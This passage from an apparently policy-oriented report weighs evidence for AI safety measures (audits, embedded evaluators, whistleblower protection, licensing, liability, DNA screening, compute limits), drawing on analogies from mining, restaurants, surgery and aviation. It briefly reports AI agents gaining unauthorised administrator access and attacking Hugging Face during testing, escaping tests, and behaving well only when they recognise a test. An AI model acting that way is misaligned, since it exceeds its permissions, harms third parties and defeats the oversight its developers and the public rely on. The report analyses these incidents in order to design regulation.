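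Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law only added another place to find them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't have to file such reports.

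Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises the results for 151 mine owners. At their mines, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. A conference version by Christensen and colleagues reports that both fell by about 11 percent. It also finds signs that productivity fell, as one would expect if the mines were working more carefully and not just keeping better records.

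Share prices responded to the disclosures, so investors were probably part of the reason. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can reduce physical harm, but listed and private mine owners differed in more than what they had to disclose. The law passed months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. A listed company owned that mine, so the disaster might have worried other listed companies more than private ones.

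The independence of the records probably mattered too. Government inspectors, rather than mine owners, write the citations that investors read. Frontier developers write their own safety reports, so those reports lack this advantage.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in the window. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, that an A brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

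The last result became famous. *Full Disclosure*, the book by Fung, Graham and Weil, used the grades as its model of a good disclosure policy, and nearly 30 places around the world introduced grades of their own. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the fall in illness probably had another cause. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and it was fading when the grades arrived. Neighbouring Orange County didn't grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate followed almost the same path:

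| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where counties had not introduced grades, and found the same "effect". When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

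Jin and Leslie (2019) agree in their reply that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it can't explain why salmonella was already falling before 1998. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones.

The correction also weakens the finding that inspection scores improved. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more generous, and Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens were cleaner. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, but without the health result, more generous inspectors could again explain the higher scores. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of over 700,000 inspections, had already found that New York's inspectors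 differed too much for the city's grades to be reliable.

Diners seem to respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12 percent relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants lowered purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. This is good evidence that behaviour changed, but it doesn't show that fewer people fell ill.

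### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and later each surgeon's. Deaths among New York's bypass patients fell, and several studies concluded that care had improved dramatically.

Those studies covered only people who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) followed elderly heart attack patients across the country, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

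Bypass patients in the two states became 2 to 5 percent healthier relative to those elsewhere, measured by their hospital costs in the year before. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. The number of bypasses rose, but only among healthier patients, who gained no detectable benefit. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Costs rose for both groups. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

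A surgeon can improve their score by turning away sicker patients, even if more patients die as a result. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 2 die, and 50 sicker ones, of whom 5 die. The death rate is 7 in 150, or 4.7 percent. If the surgeon turns away 30 of the sicker patients, 4 of the remaining 120 die, and the rate falls to 3.3 percent. But if 6 of the 30 die without surgery, total deaths rise from 7 to 10. The official figures adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can often see risks that are not recorded in the data.

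The report cards' one clear benefit was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994 and so can't show whether hospitals improved later.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

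The crash helped persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names, publishes the reports and alerts people who can fix the problem. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

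The system has collected more than a million reports, many about errors that no inspector would have seen. Its effect on accidents is unknown. American airlines have become far safer since 1976, but in that time they also installed terrain and collision warnings, bought more reliable aircraft and changed how they train crews. The system was introduced across the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. The reports can't be used to calculate accident or error rates either, because reporting is voluntary.

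### What would carry over to AI

**Independent payment** should transfer well to audits of hiring software. Like Gujarat's plants, New York's employers choose and pay their auditors, and there are enough employers and auditors for the city to match them at random. Frontier AI, by contrast, has few developers and few outside groups able to test their models. An evaluator that upsets one developer may lose much of its future work, so the conflict of interest could be worse than in Gujarat. Random assignment would also be wasteful if each evaluator needed months to learn a developer's systems. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

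An auditor's independence depends on who sets the scope of the audit as well as who pays for it. In Gujarat, the regulator's rules specified which pollutants to measure and how. But OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face break-in, and paying them from a public fund would not have widened their review.

**Random checks** are in one way easier for AI. Pollution can change between the auditor's visit and the repeat measurement, whereas a developer can save the exact version of a model and let a second team run the same tests. The small number of companies changes the arithmetic, though. If every audit has a 20 percent chance of a repeat check, an auditor with ten clients faces at least one check with probability

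1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. An auditor with one client faces only a 20 percent chance. With so few frontier developers, a regulator might as well check every audit.

Repeat checks catch auditors who lie or cut corners, but not a bad test, because a model that recognises the test and behaves well will probably do so for both audit teams. Gujarat's auditors returned to the same factory, but if an AI supplier replaces its model every month, a yearly audit describes the version in use for only one month of the year.

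Simple measures helped in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on what counted as too much pollution. Hiring has a comparable measure, the impact ratio, though it is flawed. There is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and a letter grade would only hide the disagreement about that risk.

A simple measure can also lead developers to select cases, as surgeons did. If a regulator scored developers on the share of agent tasks that went wrong, a developer could improve its score by leaving the riskiest tasks out of the count. The remedy is to start from every case at risk, as Dranove and colleagues did with patients. For AI agents, that means drawing a random sample from all the tasks they attempt, including those the developer stopped or never finished.

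Any outcome measure is harder to use when the harm is rare. An earlier version of the restaurant study by Ho and colleagues found that a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, so even sound methods could miss a large effect of restaurant grades. Los Angeles County had about 200 hospital admissions for salmonella a year. AI catastrophes are far rarer, so regulators will have to rely on near misses.

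The most important feature may be **someone able to act** on the findings. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, so an honest report could seriously harm a plant. Better audits would probably achieve more under the AI Act, which allows recalls and large fines, than under SB 53. Honest audits would lose much of their value under New York's hiring law because it is weakly enforced. Investors could provide some of the missing pressure on listed companies, as they may have done for mines, but only if they expect safety failures to cost money.

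Unlike audits, confidential reporting addresses the problem of early warning signs not reaching the people who need them. At OpenAI, the early signs in May 2026 didn't reach the leaders who later handled the Hugging Face break-in. An outside body collecting reports of such signs might have connected them and given other developers the kind of warning the TWA crew needed in 1974.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a detailed report about an agent escaping a particular test might identify the company and even the team. The promise of leniency also makes more sense for an engineer who made a mistake than for a company that skipped a safeguard to save money.

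Hiring software is also the easiest place for a government to repeat the Gujarat trial. A city could give randomly chosen employers an independently paid auditor, let the others keep choosing their own, and compare the accuracy of the audits and the later selection rates. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a trial that randomised whole companies could detect only an enormous effect.

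## Additional measures and the evidence for them

In late 2026, American lawmakers proposed many stronger AI rules, including state evaluators inside AI companies and limits on computing power. Hardly any of these measures have ever applied to AI. Much of the evidence for them is therefore what experts expect.

### Surveys of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts, 51 of whom replied. Of those who replied, 98 percent agreed that leading AI developers should test for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit their models.

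That survey asked what companies should do, which isn't the same as what would work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Agreement varied with the risk:

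| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Thresholds set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. New York's hiring law did not meet most of those conditions. The percentages are the share of experts who expect a measure to help, whatever the size of the effect, so an audit that cut the risk by 2 percent could get the same score as one that cut it by half. Only 8 percent of the experts worked in industry, and the lead researcher works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns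 for stricter rules.

A newer survey did ask about size. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this for a world with no new precautions against AI risks and for one with "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions:

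| Source of risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI with the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures imply that precautions would prevent roughly half of the expected catastrophes. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. People also tend to lower their estimates when told that governments have made an effort, whatever the effort is. The survey is decent evidence that experts think the risk can be reduced, but a legislator can't use it to choose between two bills.

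### Forecasts of pandemic risk

The best attempt to put a number on specific safeguards concerns biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 of the best generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median answers of the experts:

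| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards had two parts. AI companies would keep their best models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and the law would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove

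(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

or about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase with a different method, based on historical cases and simple modelling. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. This is equivalent to an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year.

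### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have a poor record on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

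The pandemic study has the same fault. Most of its participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

Forecasters have also overestimated what AI does outside tests, so the true risk is not necessarily higher than their forecasts. They expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but it made no detectable difference. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were closer to the result than specialists in biosecurity or virology, and that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak afterwards. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

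Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do in tests, and have sometimes overestimated how quickly those abilities would change the world. Forecasting the risk if AI gains a particular ability avoids the problem of timing, but still depends on how well test scores predict real ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends such conditional questions, and advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single number.

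Timing still matters for legislation. A rule that takes two years to start could miss the danger it was written for.

### Evaluators inside companies

SB 53 relies on developers to describe their own risks accurately. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put evaluators chosen by the state inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). These companies would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

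The lower threshold makes sense if developers need less computing power over time to achieve a given ability. If the amount needed fell by two thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

A federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, takes a similar approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a draft followed within two weeks. The act would place government evaluators in AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

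An evaluator who works in the developer's offices can see things that an occasional visitor can't, such as which tests are running without monitors. An evaluator who answered to the state and had no deadline might have objected when OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June. This is speculation, though, because nobody has tried the arrangement with an AI developer. The best evidence for it is still the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly once the polluting plants stopped choosing and paying them.

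That result also suggests a weakness in a faster federal effort. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, those auditors will have the same incentive to please the client as the auditors in Gujarat had.

Critics of embedded evaluators worry about capture. An evaluator who spends every day with a company's engineers may come to see the risks as they do, and may hope to work there. Very few people have the skills for the job, and they already move between the companies and government. One writer of the Carnegie study that Ziosi worked on has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

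The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants, so it limits how long they can stay at one site. California could also make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected. Neither rule would increase the number of qualified evaluators. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning what the job involves.

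### Whistleblowers and incident investigators

An employee may know about a problem that the company has hidden from its evaluators. Suppose 50 employees know about an unreported incident, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of telling the state. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. If legal protection covers only 10 of the 50, and the rest stay silent, the chance falls to 18 percent.

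This is why the definition of a protected employee matters. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. AB 1 would strengthen the protections. A law can protect reports to a regulator without protecting leaks to the public, which could ease any fear among companies that more protection will mean more leaks of trade secrets. A more serious limit is that employees can report only what they have understood. OpenAI's staff noticed odd behaviour in May 2026, but apparently nobody knew how important it was.

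AB 1 would also widen the duty to report incidents to cover loss-of-control cases like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI told the public a day after discovering its involvement. The wider definition could have mattered more. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal service. If AB 1 had applied and covered that event, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 6 July, five days before the main attack began.

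An incident report is useful only if someone can find out what happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided which dates and subjects its outside reviewers could examine. A permanent public body could make those decisions itself. America's National Transportation Safety Board has investigated transport accidents this way for decades. It is separate from the agencies that write the rules, so it can criticise regulators as well as companies. AB 1 doesn't go that far, but it would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to disclose information about an incident.

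Companies might cooperate less with an investigator if its findings could help someone sue them. In transport, American law addresses this by barring the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use other evidence. The same rule could apply to an AI investigator. It would probably have enough incidents to investigate, since four leading developers disclosed break-ins within three months.

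### Approval before release

Most current rules punish a company after it has done something wrong, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system, which would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. A competing bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would give the government power to block dangerous models but would set no binding safety standards.

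A licensing system lets regulators act on the risk information they receive, because a developer cannot release a model until an official has made a decision. Under SB 53, the state can receive an alarming risk summary but has no power to stop the release. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough.

This matters most for models whose weights the developer publishes. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

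There is little evidence on whether officials would make good decisions, partly because the administration won't disclose details of its informal system. Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups ask for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". AB 1's assessment before internal use comes closer to this request than a licence to release does.

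A licensing office would also have to decide quickly. If it took six months to review each model, the public would be using models two or three generations old, and developers would have a strong reason to keep their best systems for themselves. But an office that took only a week would have to rely almost entirely on the developer's own tests.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even without inspections. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution saves society $20 million on average, so it is worth taking. But if victims can win compensation in only a quarter of such cases, the company saves $5 million on average and has no financial reason to take it.

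The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company in Hugging Face's position might then have an easier claim, because ordinary negligence law would usually require it to show that the developer had been careless. SB 53 has no such provision. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that liability provisions were dropped from the law and that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

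Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident would cost $1 trillion and the developer is worth $100 billion, the developer faces at most a tenth of the loss. A true catastrophe might also leave no working courts to hear a lawsuit.

Compulsory insurance could help, since the insurer would want to check the company's precautions before any accident. But to set a premium, the insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, a fair premium could be between $10 million and $200 million. Insurers can price cover for driverless cars because they have years of claims to study, as Swiss Re's work with Waymo shows. They have been more cautious about general-purpose AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had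 asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

The American nuclear industry has one way around this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, all operators share the cost of a larger accident, and the law caps their total liability. Sharing the cost gives every operator a reason to worry about the most careless one. But the cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses, the kind that AI safety laws are mainly meant to prevent.

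Lawsuits seem to change what AI companies do. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after parents had sued the company over harm to their children. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT within weeks of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. It is unknown whether the changes reduced harm.

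A serious drawback of liability is that it can discourage disclosure, as it may have done with New York's hiring audits. Legislators can reduce this effect by letting good testing count in a company's favour, as Connecticut's hiring law does.

### Defences outside the model

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening acts on the last link in the chain, between an action and less harm. It works whether the attacker used a regulated model, a stolen one, or no AI.

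Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested screening by using simple tricks to disguise fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them the fragments. The experts in the pandemic study were rating a legal requirement to screen, not the patchy system that existed then.

The law has to bind every supplier, because an attacker can look for the most careless one. If an attacker needs eight fragments and each order has an independent 50 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of getting all eight unnoticed is

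0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percent. If one supplier doesn't screen, the attacker can buy everything there and the chance is 100 percent. The orders aren't truly independent either, since a trick that fools the software once will probably fool it eight times. Some laboratories can also make DNA with their own machines, so manufacturers of those machines would need to build in screening too.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent is to repair software before attackers can use a new model against it. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders time to do this. A warning can also give them time. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. How much such a warning helps depends on how many organisations upgrade in time, and old systems often go unrepaired for years.

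A security patch can increase the danger for people who don't install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. This is a reason to make updates automatic rather than to leave the flaw unfixed, since a capable model may find it anyway.

### Limits on pace and computing power

If AI improves faster than people can test it, slowing its development gives other safeguards more time to work. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would let California do this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish independently checked monthly figures on how they divide computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power for frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the use of new models to automate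 AI research.

Supporters of SB 27 are especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have supported a bill like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly. He now considers the danger urgent enough to take that risk.

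Some people who like the bill's aims have doubts about limiting research to a fraction of a company's computing power. Mowshowitz reports that one of them is Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator. Under such a limit, a company could expand its research by increasing its total computing power. If the limit is 30 percent, a company with 100 units can use 30 for research, and if it doubles its total to 200 by serving more customers, it can use 60. It could also relabel some research as serving customers, which is why the independent check matters. An absolute limit would stop research from growing with the company's total, but the state would have to keep revising it as methods improved.

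Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a group of forecasters, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

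The estimate comes from a model rather than observation, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everyone else's work continue. The delay would do little to give the rest of the world more time, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix something that would otherwise have gone wrong.

A law that slowed all the leading developers would improve safety more than one developer slowing down alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leader can take safety precautions in proportion to its lead. Slowing down alone shrinks that lead, while an equal slowdown by everyone preserves it. But California can't slow down developers in China, whose best models are only some months behind. If those developers kept their pace, a long delay in California would eventually put them ahead, unless other governments agreed to similar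 limits.

### What the measures cost

Opponents of stricter rules argue that they will do more harm than good. AI is already useful, so delaying it harms the people who would have benefited, including patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover. Each new duty also takes engineers away from other work, possibly including safety work.

Some rough arithmetic suggests that this argument is weak against some measures and strong against others. In the pandemic forecasts, safeguards lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. An epidemic in that study kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards save at least 850 lives a year on average. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. At that rate the safeguards are worth

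850 × $8.3 million ≈ $7 billion

a year. Even if the forecasters have overestimated the benefit tenfold, it would justify spending $700 million a year. Embedded evaluators would probably be cheap too. Ten at each of five companies, at an invented cost of $500,000 each, would come to $25 million a year.

Delaying new models is far more expensive. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. If their next models would raise that by a fifth, a year's delay would cost them $20 billion in sales, and their customers would lose benefits too. At $8.3 million per death, the delay would have to save about 2,400 lives to cover the lost sales alone, which seems unlikely for a rule about chatbots. But if the danger is a disaster that kills 1.4 million people, roughly the size implied by the 12,000 deaths a year, the delay would only have to lower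 its probability by 0.17 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so disagreements about limits on pace are mostly about how likely a catastrophe is.

Critics also say that strict rules protect large companies from competition, because only they can afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that the serious restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is convincing for companies that stay small, but less so for one about to qualify as a frontier developer, which would suddenly face the same duties as much richer rivals.

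Different rules in every state would raise costs further. Newsweek reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models. Developers would no longer have to follow several sets of rules, but the law could also block parts of AB 1 and SB 27 before anyone learned whether they worked.

### When the tests are wrong

Several of these measures depend on the same capability tests. If a test misses a dangerous ability, each measure fails to a different degree:

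| Measure | What happens if the tests miss a danger |
|---|---|
| Approval before release | Officials approve the model |
| Evaluators inside companies | They may notice warning signs in daily use, but not if they rely on the same tests |
| Whistleblower protection | It helps if an employee has noticed the danger |
| Liability | The developer still has to pay, but only after the harm and only what it can afford |
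| DNA screening | It still works |
| Early access for defenders | Defenders may get no head start, because nobody knows they need one |
| Limits on computing power | They still slow the model's development, along with that of harmless models |

Adding more checks helps less than it seems to if they share a weakness. Suppose tests miss 30 percent of models that could help somebody make a virus. A licensing office that relies on those tests will approve the same 30 percent, and so will an auditor who repeats them. If DNA screening independently stops 80 percent of the attackers who use these models, only

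0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

or 6 percent of the original danger gets past both.

This is a strong argument for putting some money into defences that don't depend on understanding the model. Screening is especially attractive because it places no burden on AI users and would also be useful against attackers without AI. But it does nothing about discrimination in hiring or an agent that escapes from a test. The nearest equivalent for escaped agents is good security at the companies they might attack. Hugging Face shut out its intruders even though OpenAI's own tests and monitors had failed.
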